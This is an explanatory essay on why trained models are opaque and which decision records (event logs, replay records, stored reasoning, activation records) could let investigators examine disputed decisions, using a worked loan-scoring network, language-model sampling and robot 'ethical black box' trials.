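# Inscrutable machine learning systems and whether records of their decisions must be designed in

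## How a trained model reaches a decision and what remains afterwards

A machine learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to help with diagnosis. Users can see a system's inputs and outputs, but often nobody, including its makers, understands the process in between. Such a system is called a *black box*, a term that covers several kinds of opacity. This opacity becomes a practical problem when somebody disputes a decision and an investigator looks for a *decision record*, which is anything stored about that decision that people can consult afterwards. What the record could contain depends on how the model works and what its operators keep after it produces an answer.

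### Weights, activations and training

Most of these systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes them as layers of connected processing units, which engineers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each unit receives numbers, multiplies each one by the strength of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results and passes a single number to the next layer. The connection strengths are called *weights*, and the numbers the units compute for a particular input are called *activations*. A bank's network applies the same weights to every applicant, but the activations differ between applicants.

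A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error, and moves on to the next example. Training also determines what the units between input and output respond to. In an image model, the first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects, without anyone having written a rule for a face. After training, the weights normally stay fixed until the developer trains the model further and releases a new version.

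### A loan decision with six weights

A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, income and debt, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Between the inputs and the final score sit two units, A and B. Engineers call them hidden units because they belong to neither the input nor the output. The lender approves any application that scores above zero. For an applicant with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.5, the calculation runs:

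- A = max(0, 2 × income − debt) = max(0, 1.2 − 0.5) = 0.7
- B = max(0, −income + 2 × debt) = max(0, −0.6 + 1.0) = 0.4
- score = A − 2 × B = 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1

The score is below zero, so the lender refuses the loan. The weights are the six multipliers: 2 and −1 going into A, −1 and 2 going into B, 1 and −2 going into the score. The activations are 0.7 and 0.4.

The instruction "max(0, …)" replaces any negative sum with zero. When both units give a positive number, as they do for the first applicant, the whole network reduces to one formula, 4 × income − 5 × debt. A second applicant has the same income but a debt of only 0.2. The sum in unit B is then −0.2, so the unit outputs zero and the formula becomes 2 × income − debt, which gives a score of 1.0 and an approval. A further 0.1 of debt would lower the first applicant's score by 0.5 and the second's by 0.1. The network used the same six weights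 for both applicants but in effect applied different rules to them, and only the activations show which rule applied to whom.

Training would have produced the six weights in steps like this one. Suppose the bank's files contain an earlier borrower with exactly the first applicant's figures, and that this borrower repaid. The score of −0.1 was then wrong. The algorithm works out how much a small increase in each weight would raise the score, and moves the weight in proportion. With a step size of one tenth, the weight from income to A goes from 2 to 2.06, the weight from debt to B goes from 2 to 1.9, and the other four change in the same way. This raises the score for these figures to about 0.27. A real training run makes a vast number of such adjustments, and the finished weights contain only their combined effect, with no record of why each weight has the value it does.

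When the program scores the refused applicant with the original weights, it holds 0.7 and 0.4 in the computer's working memory. Once it has produced the score, it no longer needs these numbers, and the next applicant's numbers replace them. The score is usually overwritten too after the program compares it with zero, so normally only the refusal remains.

An investigator can learn very little from a refusal alone. An applicant with an income of 0.2 and a debt of 0.9 would score −3.2 and be refused, just like the one who missed by a tenth of a point. If the lender had also kept the two inputs and the six weights, anyone could run the sum again and get exactly 0.7 and 0.4 back. They could also change the inputs and find that a debt of 0.45 raises the score to 0.15, enough for the loan to be approved. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, a study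 by legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, write that an explanation should be able to answer, among other questions, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. They point out that one can often answer this by varying the inputs and watching the output, without looking inside the system. This is possible only if someone has saved the inputs.

### How a language model produces an answer

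A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, does the same sort of arithmetic with billions of weights instead of six. It works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words that the program converts into numbers. Developers train it to guess the next word in existing text, as Vassar College's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025) explains, and then refine it by rewarding the outputs they prefer.

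To write a reply, the program sends the text so far through all the model's layers. The last layer yields a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the program picks a token. It adds that token to the end of the text, and the model computes the next one from the longer text (Wollowski, 2024, *Large Language Models*). A reply of 300 tokens therefore takes roughly 300 passes through the layers, each with its own activations.

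How the software picks a token is a design choice. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities (*sampling*). *Large Language Models*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, illustrates the difference with a sentence that begins "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with the capital of France. Unrestricted sampling occasionally picks very improbable tokens, and in the slides it produces "accordion Tuesday gravel". A common compromise, nucleus sampling, draws only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 90 per cent.

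A further setting, the temperature, sharpens or flattens the odds before the draw. If the last layer gives token w a score s(w), then at temperature T its probability is

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Imagine that a lender hands loan applications to a language model as text, and that at temperature 1 the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.7 and "approve" 0.3, with nothing else in play. At temperature 0.5 the figures become about 0.84 and 0.16, and at temperature 2 about 0.60 and 0.40. With sampling at temperature 1, the same applicant would get the loan in three runs out of ten.

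The chosen token remains because it is part of the reply, but the probabilities and the random draw normally disappear along with the activations. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, prints a full sample response in which the field for token probabilities is an empty list. A stored "refuse" therefore doesn't show whether "approve" had a probability of 0.3 or 0.003, and running the model on the same application again may produce a different answer.

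Some activations are kept after the pass that produced them. For each token it processes, the model computes key-value states, which it uses when processing later tokens. OpenAI keeps these states after a request so that when another request begins with the same text, the system need not process that text again, and it charges up to 95 per cent less for the reused part. On GPT-5.6 and later models, the shared opening must be at least 1,024 tokens long, so a loan application of a few hundred words would qualify only if lengthy standing instructions came before it. OpenAI stores the states on individual machines for no more than 24 hours, as encrypted arrays of numbers without the words they came from. Although the company built this store to save computing time, it contains part of what a full record of the computation would contain.

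### Written reasoning and tool calls

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model generates this *written reasoning*, also called the chain of thought, in the same way as any other tokens. It helps because each pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much the model can compute before it produces a token, but every later pass can use the steps already written. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then justifies the answer line by line. A reasoning model first works through the clues, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and rejects two of them before answering "coffee bean".

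The reasoning text a model writes before its answer is in plain language, so it could help explain how a decision came about, but it may not reflect what actually produced the answer. It is often long. In one usage count that OpenAI publishes, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model generated were reasoning. Developers can set how much reasoning a model writes and can turn it off on some models, though not on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship.

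OpenAI does not show customers the raw reasoning of the models it hosts, but they can request a summary. According to a version of the guide that covers GPT-5.5, earlier questions and answers stay in the text the model works from as a conversation continues, while the earlier reasoning is removed. But for GPT-5.6 and later, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, documents a setting that includes reasoning from previous turns.

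Anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss, and whoever runs the model can read its reasoning in full. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* instructs operators to drop the reasoning messages from later turns once the model has given its final answer, though tool calls may remain. This removes the reasoning only from what the model reads next, so an operator can still save all of it to disk, provided that someone has written the code to do so.

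A model makes tool calls when it works as an *agent*, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions as well as replying. A tool call is text in a set format that the software around the model recognises and carries out. A lending agent might request a credit report, read the result, write more reasoning, run a calculation and enter a refusal in the bank's database. OpenAI has developers keep the reasoning during such a sequence, because the model needs it to continue, and drop it when the final answer arrives.

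A model's actions tend to leave more records than its reasoning does, because each action involves another system. A database entry remains, for example, and a credit agency may log a request. But different parties hold these records under different rules. OpenAI notes that data sent to an outside tool provider falls under that provider's retention policy, and that the temporary workspaces where its hosted agents run code disappear, along with their files, when they expire.

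The company that runs the model may also keep records. By default, OpenAI holds logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if the law requires it, and these may contain prompts and responses. One of its main interfaces also stores response data for at least 30 days unless the customer switches this off. Customers approved for "zero data retention" can also keep their content out of the abuse logs, with some exceptions. These periods serve the provider's needs and the customer's convenience. A borrower who complains three months after a refusal may find that the provider has deleted the prompt and the lender never saved a copy.

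### Two claims about records

The first claim, the *storage claim*, is that a system will keep enough information about a decision only if someone designed it to. It generalizes a comparison that Doshi-Velez and colleagues draw between people and machines. A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can usually still give them when a patient sues. An AI system does not store information about its decisions automatically, so someone has to decide in advance whether it should. Designers can make it store inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly, and such a record can be more accurate than human memory. Logs and caches kept for other reasons already preserve some of this information, so the dispute is over what counts as enough.

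The *readability claim* holds that a record people can understand will exist only if someone designed the model to produce one. Doshi-Velez and colleagues offer some support for this claim. A model's inputs may be thousands of pixel values or medical codes, so designers who want an explanation in terms such as age or hypertension generally have to list those terms beforehand and train the system on examples of them.

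The loan network shows how one of the two claims could be true and the other false. A lender could permanently store both units' values for every applicant, such as 0.7 and 0.4, but neither number would be labelled with its meaning. With two units, a patient reader can work out that A is something like income left over after debt and B something like overstretch. Nobody can do that by eye for a model with billions of weights. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour, are trying to do it with better tools. If they succeed, the readability claim is false, because people could read a record that no designer had made readable. The storage claim could still be true, because those tools need a computation to analyse, either saved at the time or run again from saved inputs.

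## What makes a decision process a black box

Whether a decision process is a black box depends on who is looking at it. An applicant refused by a bank, the clerk who typed in her figures and the engineer who trained the model know very different amounts about the same process. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* cites the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every relevant element of it. Many writers are less careful to specify the observer. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* points out that opacity can mean either a property of the system or the situation of the people trying to understand it.

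The reference to time is useful when an investigation starts months after the decision. An engineer could have read the values of the loan network's hidden units while they were in memory, but not after the next applicant's values replaced them. The process then became more opaque, even though nobody had changed the model.

"Black box" can also mean almost the opposite, the flight recorder that investigators recover after an air crash. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale uses both meanings in *The Black Box Society* (2015) to describe companies that record people's lives in growing detail but keep secret what they do with the recordings. A single system can also fit both meanings. For example, a lender could use a model that nobody understands and attach a recorder that stores everything the model does.

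### Secrecy, lack of training and scale

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) traces opacity to three sources. Companies and governments keep their systems secret, most people lack the technical training to read code, and the size and workings of models learned from data make them too complicated for even trained readers to follow. Disclosure ends secrecy, and an expert can make up for a lack of training, but neither is enough to make such a model understandable.

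Secrecy alone can make a decision process a black box, as credit scoring shows. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, which adds up points for facts about a borrower, such as her debt ratio, the average age of her accounts and her number of late payments, and converts the total into a probability. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO gave interpretability as a reason for choosing this method. Anyone with the list of points could check a score by hand, but a borrower without the list sees only her file and her score, so the rule is a black box to her even though FICO's staff can follow it.

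Companies may keep such a list private to protect trade secrets or to prevent people from gaming the rule, as Selbst and Barocas (2018) note in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. In Lipton's example of gaming, a borrower improves her debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending no more than before, which doesn't make her more able to repay. Selbst and Barocas add that some scoring systems are secret in a stronger sense, because the people they score don't know that the systems exist. But they don't consider these problems specific to machine learning, since a committee that meets in private raises the same objection.

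Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, attributes black boxes mainly to this kind of opacity. He argues that people can always understand software at the level of its design and purpose, and that those with power over a system are the ones who make it a black box. His argument fits the secret scoring rule well but a language model less well, because knowing that a bank built a system to predict repayment does not tell an applicant why it refused her.

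Scale can make a model opaque even when the other two sources of opacity are absent. Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss, and many engineers have the training to inspect its weights, yet the model is still a black box to them. According to Creel, an expert with the input and the weights could in principle trace every unit's response and predict the network's output, but she would still not know why it classified an image correctly or how much each unit contributed. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) criticise the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works and govern it, and published weights are a clear example of the difference.

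### Inscrutable models and nonintuitive ones

Selbst and Barocas adapt Burrell's list. Setting aside secrecy and lack of expertise, they divide the rest into two problems. A model is *inscrutable* when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot in practice inspect or make sense of them. It is *nonintuitive* when people can see which relationships it relies on but cannot say why those relationships should hold.

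They call a model inscrutable if a person cannot work out mentally what it would do with a given input. They name four mathematical properties that make this easier: linearity (equal changes in an input always have equal effects), monotonicity (an input always pushes the output in the same direction), continuity (small changes never cause sudden jumps), and low dimensionality (there are few inputs).

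The loan network does fairly well on these properties. Its score is not linear, since the same extra debt costs some applicants five times as much as others. But more debt never raises the score, more income never lowers it, the score has no jumps, and two inputs fit on a sheet of graph paper. With all six weights disclosed, a reader can go through the cases for any applicant who has some income:

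- If debt is at most half of income, unit B is zero and the score is 2 × income − debt. This is always above zero, so the lender approves.
- If debt is between half of income and twice income, both units are active and the score is 4 × income − 5 × debt. This is above zero only if debt is less than 0.8 × income.
- If debt is at least twice income, unit A is zero and the score is 2 × income − 4 × debt. This is always below zero, so the lender refuses.

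The whole network therefore applies one rule: approve if debt is less than four-fifths of income. None of the six weights is 0.8, and a reader could study them for a long time without noticing the rule. The method also quickly becomes impractical as units are added. Each hidden unit is either active or zero, so two units allow four combinations, and the three above cover everyone with an income. Fifty units, given enough inputs, allow more than a thousand trillion combinations.

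A rule can be easy to understand and still not make sense. Suppose the second input measured how much fruit an applicant buys. The arithmetic would be just as easy to follow, but nobody could explain why buying fruit should count against a borrower. Selbst and Barocas quote a similar example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, in which marketers choose which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast. Machine learning produces many such rules because people use it to find patterns they would not have thought of.

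Sometimes the explanation for a model's rule lies outside the model. Lipton describes a model, reported by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more aggressively and more of them survived. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that produced the pattern. A record of one patient's score, however detailed, would not have revealed the treatment's role. Selbst and Barocas conclude that to learn why a model has the rules it has, people need documentation of how its developers built it. A decision record can show how a model treated an applicant, but an applicant who argues that the rule itself is unjustified also needs the history of the model.

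### Why complete access is not enough

Lipton objects to the common assumption that simple statistical models are transparent and neural networks are not. He separates three things that people mean by transparency:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation.
- *Decomposability*: every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
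- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for example that it will always arrive at the same solution.

A linear model with very many inputs may be harder to simulate than a small neural network. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, can have thousands of branches even though each applicant passes through only a few, so an investigator can follow a single decision without grasping the whole model. Creel warns against calling a model transparent because one path is easy to follow, since that path might end immediately in an error message. She is right if the goal is to predict what the model will do next, but an investigator looking into one disputed refusal may need only the path that led to it.

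Even in a decomposable model, a number that looks meaningful can be misleading. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who takes that weight as the effect of the vaccine could get even the direction of the effect wrong.

The values inside a neural network are less fixed still. Take the loan network and double the two weights going into unit A, from 2 and −1 to 4 and −2. Then halve A's weight in the final score, from 1 to 0.5. For the refused applicant, the calculation becomes:

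- A = max(0, 4 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5) = 1.4
- B = 0.4, as before
- score = 0.5 × 1.4 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.1

A has doubled, but the score is unchanged. The same is true for every other applicant, because max(0, 2x) always equals 2 × max(0, x), and the halved output weight cancels the doubling. Any positive number would work in place of 2, so infinitely many versions of this network give every applicant the same score but have different internal values.

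Suppose an auditor compares the stored activations of two lenders, one with each version. For the same applicant, she finds 0.7 at one lender and 1.4 at the other. A adds the same amount to both scores, because multiplying each activation by its output weight gives 0.7 in both cases. From the activations alone, she might wrongly conclude that the second lender attaches twice as much importance to whatever A measures. She also needs the weights that were in use on the day of the decision. In practice, a lack of algorithmic transparency means that training might have produced either version, depending on where the weights started, and that a retrained model may use a different scale for the same unit.

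### The rule, the program and the run

Creel limits her account to opacity that remains even for skilled people with full access to a system, which excludes opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training. She distinguishes three kinds of knowledge such people might have. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the overall rule that turns inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the program's code carries out that rule. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and data it used. She argues that a person can have any one of these without the others.

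A loan officer who knows only that the bank approves debts below four-fifths of income has functional transparency but knows nothing about the network's six weights. An engineer could replace the network with a single line of code that computes 0.8 × income − debt and approves anything above zero, and the decisions would be identical even though the structure had changed. The structure can also contain errors even when the rule is correct. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, used two software packages to calculate the same model, and Creel reports that comparing the results exposed coding errors that the field had not known about.

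Someone can know both the rule and the code and still not know what happened in an individual case. Suppose the refused applicant's debt was really 0.4, but a credit agency had reported it as 0.5. Her true figure was under the limit of 0.48, so she should have got the loan. The rule is the one the bank wanted and the code works, so inspecting them will not reveal the mistake. Somebody has to find out which number the program received. Creel gives the example of telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can change individual bits of stored data. Reading the software would not show that this had happened during a particular flight.

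Run transparency is the form most directly relevant to decision records, and it can be missing even when everything about the model is public. A borrower's expert might download the same language model that a bank uses. She still could not tell from the weights whether a given run ended in refusal or approval, because she would lack the bank's instructions to the model, the text of the application as the bank's software presented it, the temperature and the random draw.

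Humphreys once described computations as opaque partly because they run too fast for people to follow. Creel replies that speed is not the obstacle, since a person can examine the code and logs after the run. This works only if logs exist and contain what the person needs. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, have considered using deep learning to sort collisions, a process that keeps only about 100 of the 600 million events detected each second. Nobody can later check the decision to discard an event, because the data it was based on is deleted.

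Even a full log may be too long to use. Creel notes that checking a step-by-step printout of a large computation could take more than a lifetime. Storing a run therefore makes run transparency possible but does not guarantee it, and how much an investigator learns depends on what went wrong. A wrong debt figure is easy to spot in a list of inputs, but a fault spread over billions of multiplications is hard to find even if the log records every one.

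### Are people black boxes too?

A loan officer who rejects an applicant on a bad feeling is hard to fit into any of these definitions. Lipton says that humans have none of his three forms of transparency. Nobody can step through the officer's reasoning, give a meaning to each part of his brain or prove how his experience shaped him. He may not know the reason for his decision himself, and people often give reasons that did not influence what they decided.

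Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people apply a double standard to human and machine decisions. They quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-groomed young applicant than an unshaven one. People accept such decisions if the person can offer sensible reasons afterwards, and don't ask what happened in the brain. When a neural network decides, many of them do ask about its inner workings. Zerilli and colleagues suggest that this is because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society, also think that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

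Zerilli and colleagues do not oppose a right to explanation, but they dispute the level at which explanations should be given. They take these levels from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One can explain behaviour physically, by design (how the parts work together), or by treating the thing as an agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her friends learn nothing useful from a description of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithmic decisions to work similarly, by giving a few important factors in terms that people can use. In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee said that systems with a substantial effect on people's lives should not be used without a full and satisfactory explanation of their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues worry that such a strict demand could do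 harm by keeping accurate systems out of medicine or law in favour of people who could not meet the standard either.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, use the example of the Boeing 737 Max crash that killed 189 people on Lion Air Flight 610. The aircraft's automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor, which failed. In the language of beliefs and desires, the system "believed" that the aircraft's nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. This description is correct, but it doesn't help an engineer prevent the next crash, because she needs to know that the design depended on a single sensor.

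Günther and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that explanations of this kind matter for people too, as when a neurological disorder makes somebody swear at strangers. But they argue that, in practice, engineers can examine and change the design of an algorithm far more easily than anyone can examine or change a brain, and that this control gives them responsibility. They also mention, without developing the point, that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that may protect them from intrusive inspection.

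In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that machines may be as transparent as people but denies that this is good enough. He argues that the hidden processes in people are fairly stable, similar from person to person, and safe, while AI systems differ widely in their data, design and goals. A biased loan officer will be biased in familiar ways, but a model may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. "Safe" seems generous, since Hill himself accepts that hidden processes in people lead to racist decisions. Uniformity also counts partly against him, because one model applies the same weights to every applicant, while a hundred loan officers each rely on their own hunches. This makes the model's behaviour easier to study, though a single fault can affect everyone.

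Zerilli and colleagues have a good case about the explanation an ordinary applicant should receive, but their argument is weaker against a demand for records. If a loan officer says he refused someone because of her debt, nobody can test that by putting him back in the same state of mind and showing him the same file with a lower figure. An investigator can run the equivalent test on a model if the bank kept the inputs, the model version and the settings. It would therefore be consistent to expect the same kind of reasons from people and machines but require better records of the machines.

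## Kinds of decision record and what each costs

To prepare for a complaint from the applicant it refused, the bank could save several kinds of record. An *event log* holds the system's inputs, outputs and actions, with times. A *replay record* holds what somebody needs to run the same computation again. The bank could also store the model's written reasoning, or an *activation record*, which contains the numbers computed inside the model. These records help answer different questions, and their size for a single decision ranges from a few kilobytes to many gigabytes.

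### Event logs

An event log of the refusal might have three entries: the application arrived at 10:02, the credit agency supplied a debt figure of 0.5 at 10:03, and the program entered a refusal in the database at 10:04. If the applicant's true debt was 0.4, an investigator can find the agency's mistake in minutes. She can also see what didn't happen, for example that no employee looked at the case before the refusal. But she can't tell from the log how the model used the debt figure, or whether a lower one would have changed the outcome.

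Text takes up little space. At four bytes per token, a long decision of 10,000 tokens fills about 40 kilobytes. Agents produce far more text, because the software around them usually sends the whole session back to the model with every request. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a programming agent that sent about 480,000 tokens per request and 15.31 billion in total. The provider had already processed 99.3 per cent of these and took them from its cache. A log that copied every request in full would take about 61 gigabytes, while one that stored only the new text would take roughly 430 megabytes.

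### The "ethical black box" for robots

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that every robot should carry an event log equivalent to a flight recorder. It would continuously record sensor readings and relevant internal status, so that investigators could discover how and why a robot caused an accident. Winfield and Jirotka called it an "ethical black box" because they thought it would be unethical to leave it out.

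*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) uses a fictional case to show how such a recorder might help. An elderly woman falls at home, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The recorder has no entry for the fall, so the robot never detected it. Other entries show that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, which passed on fall-sensor data, and that it asked aloud for help with the connection. The investigators can therefore explain the missing alarm without knowing anything about the robot's inner computation.

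In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield describes a prototype recorder for the e-puck, a small robot with two motors. Each record contains the robot's type and serial number, two motor values, eight infrared readings, the battery level and a decision code. Code 1 might mean "stop" and code 2 "turn left". The record can also include an angle and a reason for the decision, such as an obstacle on the right. His team tested another version on the MIRO robot.

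*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) followed with a draft open standard. It suggests saving movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds, and user commands whenever they occur. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues also hope that robots will use the recorder to answer users who ask "Why did you just do that?", but they concede in a footnote that a robot reading its own recorder would break the one-way rule.

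The standard makes the decision code and its reason optional and leaves the meaning of each code to the manufacturer or operator. A robot could therefore comply without recording any decisions. Each record ends with a checksum, a number computed from the record's contents that reveals accidental damage. The standard does not call for a cryptographic checksum, so someone who deliberately altered a record could compute a new checksum to match. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) describes the draft standard as incomplete because it covers only the data and its format.

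RoboTIPS, the research project behind the recorder, has tested it in mock accident investigations. According to RoboTIPS (2025), two investigators correctly worked out what part a care robot called Pepper had played in an accident staged in July 2022. In June 2023, investigators traced the strange behaviour of a toy robot dog to a software virus. That time the team staged only the investigation, partly because acting out psychological harm to a child would have been unethical.

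A third trial, in February 2024, is more informative because the recorder partly failed. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse worker who wears a powered exoskeleton on his arms. A colleague falls during a scuffle with him, and later a box drops on him while he works alone. The recorder was meant to save 12 values every second, but a fault that day lost the readings from the muscle sensors. The remaining data showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that the worker had not pushed his colleague, but the investigators had little confidence in this without the missing readings.

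For the second accident, the investigators found that every value had dropped to zero and concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power. They were right, since the organisers had disconnected it. Winfield and colleagues call the evidence "clear and unambiguous", yet they also recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry, because a broken recorder could produce the same zeros as a broken robot. The log alone therefore did not justify so much confidence. The investigators also found the data hard to interpret, asked for a tool to plot or animate it, and warned that logs can be misleading because they record only part of what happened.

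These trials suggest that people can use a simple log well alongside witness statements. They don't show how much the log added, because RoboTIPS reports no comparison with investigators who worked without one. Pepper also followed a script written by the team, so the trial did not test whether a log helps to explain a trained model's decision.

### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

Flight recorders came into use in 1958, and those on modern aircraft record more than 1,000 quantities. They typically keep the last 17 to 25 hours, while a car's recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. An altitude of 3,000 metres means the same to a pilot, a manufacturer and an investigator, whether or not anyone records it. The same is true of a robot's battery level and wheel angles, but an investigator needs the manufacturer's list to interpret a decision code.

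Neural network activations normally have no such list, and in the loan network the same unit can hold 0.7 or 1.4 with no difference in the score. Copying the flight recorder's design would therefore solve the problem of storing a neural network's activations, but not the problem of interpreting them.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) overlooks this difference when it proposes recording the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", the part responsible for its ethical reasoning. It claims that an investigator could then discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. This is plausible if engineers built the governor from explicit rules and named its states, but it wouldn't follow for a neural network trained to do the same job. The paper also doesn't specify which data to record, how often, or over what period.

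### Replay records

A replay record lets an investigator change an input and see what happens. For the loan network, the two inputs and six weights were enough. For a language model, the record must contain the exact text the model received, including the bank's standing instructions, as well as the model version, temperature and other settings. It also needs the results of every tool call, because the credit agency may return a different figure next month.

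Random choices belong in the record too. If the bank has saved every token the model generated, an investigator can feed the same text through the model again and recompute the activations without the random draws. She can also see how probable "approve" was when the model generated "refuse". She needs the draws themselves to check that the software picked tokens the way the bank describes.

With these materials, she can try a debt of 0.4, remove a sentence from the application, or run the unchanged case a hundred times and count the refusals. These tests show which inputs made a difference, but not what the model's internal numbers mean. They also depend on the rerun matching the original, which is hard to guarantee.

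The inputs and chosen tokens take up about 40 kilobytes for a decision of 10,000 tokens. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, but one copy serves every decision made with that version. A bank that rents a hosted model cannot save the weights itself, so it depends on the provider to keep the version available.

Rerunning a decision is cheap. OpenAI charged $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 in January 2026, according to *Don't Break the Cache* (2026). At those prices, rerunning a decision with 8,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens 100 times would cost $4.20.

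### Stored written reasoning

Aircraft carry a second recorder that preserves what the pilots say to each other. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues modelled their own recorder partly on it, as they describe in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*. Stored written reasoning is more like this voice recording than like a table of altitudes. An investigator can read it without special tools, but has to judge how well the words reflect what led to the decision. Webb and colleagues similarly want investigators to weigh a robot's account of its own actions against witnesses and expert opinion.

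Reasoning text can include options that the model considered and dropped, which an event log lacks. A lending agent might write that it could ask the applicant for a recent bank statement, then decide that the credit report is enough. The log would not show this, because the agent never sent the request. But the reasoning text omits any influence that the model did not put into words.

Scientists, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting consensus. Under its guidance on agents, developers should log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs and outcomes. They should also record reasoning traces that cover how the agent divided its goal into steps, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

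If an agent writes down how it divided the task into steps and which plans it rejected, software can save that text. It is harder to record which inputs influenced the decision, because an agent's statement that a credit report influenced it is only a claim about its own computation. An investigator with a replay record could test that claim by removing the report and running the case again. A developer who wants to record influence therefore needs more than stored text.

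The guidance gives further duties to organisations that run agents, such as making log tampering detectable. When several agents work together, whoever coordinates them has to keep their records consistent. Google's security approach, which the guidance uses as an example, is to record intermediate reasoning only where feasible and to treat the logs as a target for attackers, since they may contain sensitive data. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, had already recommended that standards bodies develop requirements for such audit trails in safety-critical uses of AI.

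Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a fixed format for this kind of record, with fields for the claim behind an action, the type of reasoning it requires, the evidence, the tests carried out, what failed, what is missing, and a verdict. A lending agent's record might contain the claim that the applicant is unlikely to repay, cite her debt of 0.5 as evidence, and list confirmation of that figure as missing. They also require a record with a verdict before the system makes any lasting change, such as storing a memory or approving a plan.

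Chang and Chang illustrate the rule with a rescue operation during a flood. A model predicts with high confidence that a planned route will work, but its reliability measures suggest that the prediction has little basis. The system puts the plan on hold and sends a drone to look. It then adds a revised claim, leaves the old one in place, and approves a different route. Chang and Chang compare TRACE to a flight recorder, which does not fly the aircraft. But a TRACE record can stop an action, whereas Winfield and Jirotka's device must never affect the robot.

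The scores in a TRACE record measure whether it complies with the stated policy. Chang and Chang say that the scores do not measure the quality of the reasoning, and that no objective number could. If the policy only requires a source for every figure, a refusal based on the credit agency's wrong figure could get full marks. The format also organises the case for an action, but the model may have proposed that action for other reasons. Chang and Chang present the flood example as an illustration and leave a test of the complete system to future work.

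### Activation records

An activation record preserves the numbers from the original run, so an investigator doesn't have to trust a rerun. Consider a language model that is 8,192 numbers wide and has 80 layers, which means that each layer passes on a list, or vector, of 8,192 numbers for every token. If each number takes two bytes, the sum is:

- one token in one layer: 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes
- one token in all layers: 16,384 × 80 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes
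- a decision of 10,000 tokens: about 13 gigabytes

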